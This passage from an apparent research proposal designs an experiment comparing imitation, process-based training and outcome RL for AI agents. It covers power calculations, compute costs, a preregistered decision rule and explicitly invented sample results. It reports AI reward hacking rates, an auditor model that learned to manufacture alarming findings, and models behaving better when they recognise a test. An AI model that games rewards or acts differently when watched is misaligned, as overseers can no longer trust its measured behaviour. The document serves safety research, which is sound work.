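Here n is the number of training runs per arm, M is the number of test tasks, and a is the number of attempts per task in each run. The spread between runs of the same recipe, σ, is assumed to be 2 points. The gap between two arms also varies from task to task, with an assumed standard deviation τ of 25 points. A single attempt on a typical task has variance v = 0.12, or 1,200 in squared percentage points.

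With eight runs and 1,000 tasks, SE² = 1.0 + 0.625 + 0.075 = 1.7, so the standard error is 1.3 points. Three pairwise comparisons require a stricter test than one to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%. Under that test, a real gap must be at least 3.68 standard errors, or 4.8 points, to have a 90% chance of being detected.

| Runs per arm | Test tasks | Smallest detectable gap, in points |
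|---|---|---|
| 3 | 500 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 6.9 |
| 8 | 500 | 5.7 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 4.8 |
| 20 | 500 | 4.8 |

Doubling the number of tasks takes far fewer resources than adding 12 runs per arm. The assumed σ is the least certain input. If σ were 4.4 points, as in the Greek fine-tuning study, eight runs and 1,000 tasks would detect only gaps of 8.7 points or more. The researchers should therefore measure σ in a small pilot with repeated runs before they choose n.

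The three main arms and the own-success arm get eight runs per model family at the middle level. The main arms get three runs at each of the other levels, and random rewards get three at the middle level only. With tuning, the runs use about 23,700 exaFLOPs. At 42 trillion operations per second per GPU, that is 157,000 GPU-hours, or about $310,000 at $2 an hour. Agents that wait for commands to finish would use their GPUs less efficiently. Khatri and colleagues used more than twice as many GPU-hours to study outcome RL alone.

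### Side effects

All models face 300 scenarios that test the five behaviours described earlier, from reward hacking to reasoning that hides intentions. Only half of the scenarios show signs of grading. Results from a much smaller set could be misleading. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that in a 25-scenario test by the company Gray Swan, reward hacking rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In a set that small, a single scenario that always triggers reward hacking adds 4 points to a model's rate, which is more than the 3.3-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, whose rate was 4.1%.

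Raters judge whole attempts because a sequence of actions can be unacceptable even when each step looks acceptable. OpenAI notes that this could happen in the access token incident. It is a particular risk for process-based training, since its grader approves actions one at a time.

An automated auditor can search for misbehaviour that the scenarios miss, but it needs checking too. When Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded an auditor for the concerning behaviour it found, it learned to manufacture alarming findings. Comparing pairs of investigations worked better, and including harmless models in training kept false alarms low. The auditor in this design should therefore examine some models with planted faults and some without, and should never be told which arm a model comes from.

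If models recognise a test, their rates may be distorted but still useful for comparisons. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often reasoned about how they were being evaluated. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests, but those that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use.

The researchers measure incidents twice, first at equal compute and then at equal performance. The equal-compute measurement uses the finished models at 150 exaFLOPs. The equal-performance measurement uses the first version of each model to reach 25% honest success on the development tasks. Imitation needs separate, shorter runs for the equal-performance measurement.

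### Registering the decision rule

Before the final runs start, the researchers publish the claim, the budgets, the search ranges, the analysis code and a digital fingerprint of the test set, which someone outside the team keeps. They also say what will happen to crashed runs, because dropping failures would flatter whichever method is least stable. The registered rule is:

1. One signal beats another if the interval for the gap excludes zero, in the same direction, in both model families. (Each interval covers 98.3%, to allow for three comparisons.)
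2. Two arms are equivalent if the whole interval lies within 5 points of zero in both families.
3. Any other result is undecided.
4. The researchers recommend a signal only if the upper 95% limit on its incident rate at 150 exaFLOPs is below 7%.

Afterwards they release the ledger, code, weights, training data and every test output, except anything that would help an attacker. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a project from a training course, published its code, trained weights, training texts and all evaluation outputs.

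### A sample result

These figures are invented. Each gap between two arms with eight runs has an interval of plus or minus 3.1 points, and the incident rates are averages over both families.

| Arm | Honest success, Olmo | Honest success, Qwen | Incidents at 150 exaFLOPs | Incidents at 25% honest success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, full elicitation | 14% | 19% | 2% | – |
| Imitation | 29% | 31% | 3% | 3% |
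| Process-based training | 27% | 33% | 4% | 4% |
| Outcome RL | 34% | 36% | 9% | 4% |
| Imitation of own successes | 33% | 35% | 8% | 4% |
| Random rewards | 15% | 24% | 2% | – |

| Conclusion | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome RL beats imitation at this budget | Yes | It leads by 5 points in both families |
| Outcome RL beats process-based training | No | With Qwen, the gap of 3 points could be zero |
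| Imitation and process-based training are equivalent | No | The gap could be as large as 5.1 points in either direction |
| Outcome RL beats imitation because it learns from failures | No | Imitating only the model's own successes does about as well |
| Correct rewards explain all of Qwen's gain from outcome RL | No | Random rewards produce 5 of the 17 points |
| At equal ability, outcome RL causes more incidents | No | At 25% honest success, its rate equals that of process-based training |
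| The finished outcome RL model is safe enough to recommend | No | Its incident rate is 9% |

Outcome RL, the signal with the most honest successes, therefore fails the safety condition. The other two pass, since the upper limit is about 6.5% even for process-based training, but the experiment can't show which of them is better. A researcher who had not registered the rule might be tempted to raise the safety threshold to 12% and declare outcome RL the winner.

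These conclusions would not extend to models a hundred times larger, tasks that take days, or pipelines that combine signals. *CUA-Master*, for example, uses outcome RL after imitation to get past a plateau, whereas this design keeps the arms separate after the warm-up.

### A version for a small laboratory

A laboratory with about $10,000 for computing could run the three main arms and the own-success control three times each, at 50 exaFLOPs per run, and use another 50 exaFLOPs to tune each main arm. The total is 750 exaFLOPs, or about 5,000 GPU-hours.

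| Cut | Cost |
|---|---|
| Olmo 3 only | The result may depend on one model's training history |
| Only the lowest budget | A reversal at larger budgets would go unnoticed |
| Three runs per arm and 300 test tasks | Gaps below about 9 points are likely to go undetected |
| An existing model as step grader, with no human labels | The process arm gets that model's errors, and perhaps knowledge the other arms lack |
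| No random rewards | Nobody can tell how much of RL's gain needed correct feedback |
| 50 side-effect scenarios | Even with no incidents, a rate of almost 6% stays plausible |

The ledger, the registered rule and the well-prompted baseline cost little, so the laboratory should keep them.

Researchers who can't afford to train models can still test released ones. The Olmo project publishes versions from before and after outcome RL. vigji used them to repeat the work on reward-seeking by Højmark and colleagues, and did not find the effect of RL that they had reported. A test like this shows side effects of one outcome RL recipe, but it has no imitation or process-based arm for comparison, and a null result in a small open model is weak evidence about the production models in the original study.

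### What frontier developers have disclosed

These comparisons matter most at the budgets of frontier developers, who rarely publish what their training runs used. Their 2026 disclosures deal mainly with safeguards. The 20% estimate for monitoring is one of the few figures an outsider can enter directly in a ledger.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues. According to The Indian Express, the guidelines recommend cleaning RL datasets with both AI agents and manual review, penalising attempts to exploit the environment, hiding the model's reasoning from automated graders and keeping transcripts in storage that nobody can alter. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model's outputs, for example as training data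 or grades. A small laboratory could adopt most of these practices. Tracing matters especially for the imitation arm, because a teacher that turns out to cheat may have affected every student.

But the same practices make it harder to interpret comparisons between a frontier model and an academic one. Outcome RL on a cleaned dataset with penalties for reward hacking differs from plain outcome RL, and its side effects may be much smaller. Developers would have to report how many tasks they removed and how often the penalties applied before outsiders could separate the effect of the reward from that of the cleaning.

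OpenAI also tracks signs of misalignment from step to step during RL. If it published those records alongside task scores, they would show how incidents change with performance in a large model, which is half of what the proposed experiment measures. The company has instead published its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, which is much less useful here. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the perplexity figures come from internal code that outsiders can't check, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that they miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

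Outside assessors may soon see more, because OpenAI signed agreements in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo's six researchers will get results from RL runs, with rewards and the available reasoning, and can query versions of models saved during training. Their access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The researchers can explain how removals affect their conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised.

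Apollo will examine whether training rewarded subversion, not which signal works better, but the same kind of access would be enough to check a ledger. Developers who want to keep the size of a run secret could publish proportions, for instance that grading took 15% of the compute and tuning took twice as much as the final run. Assessors could confirm these without releasing the totals.
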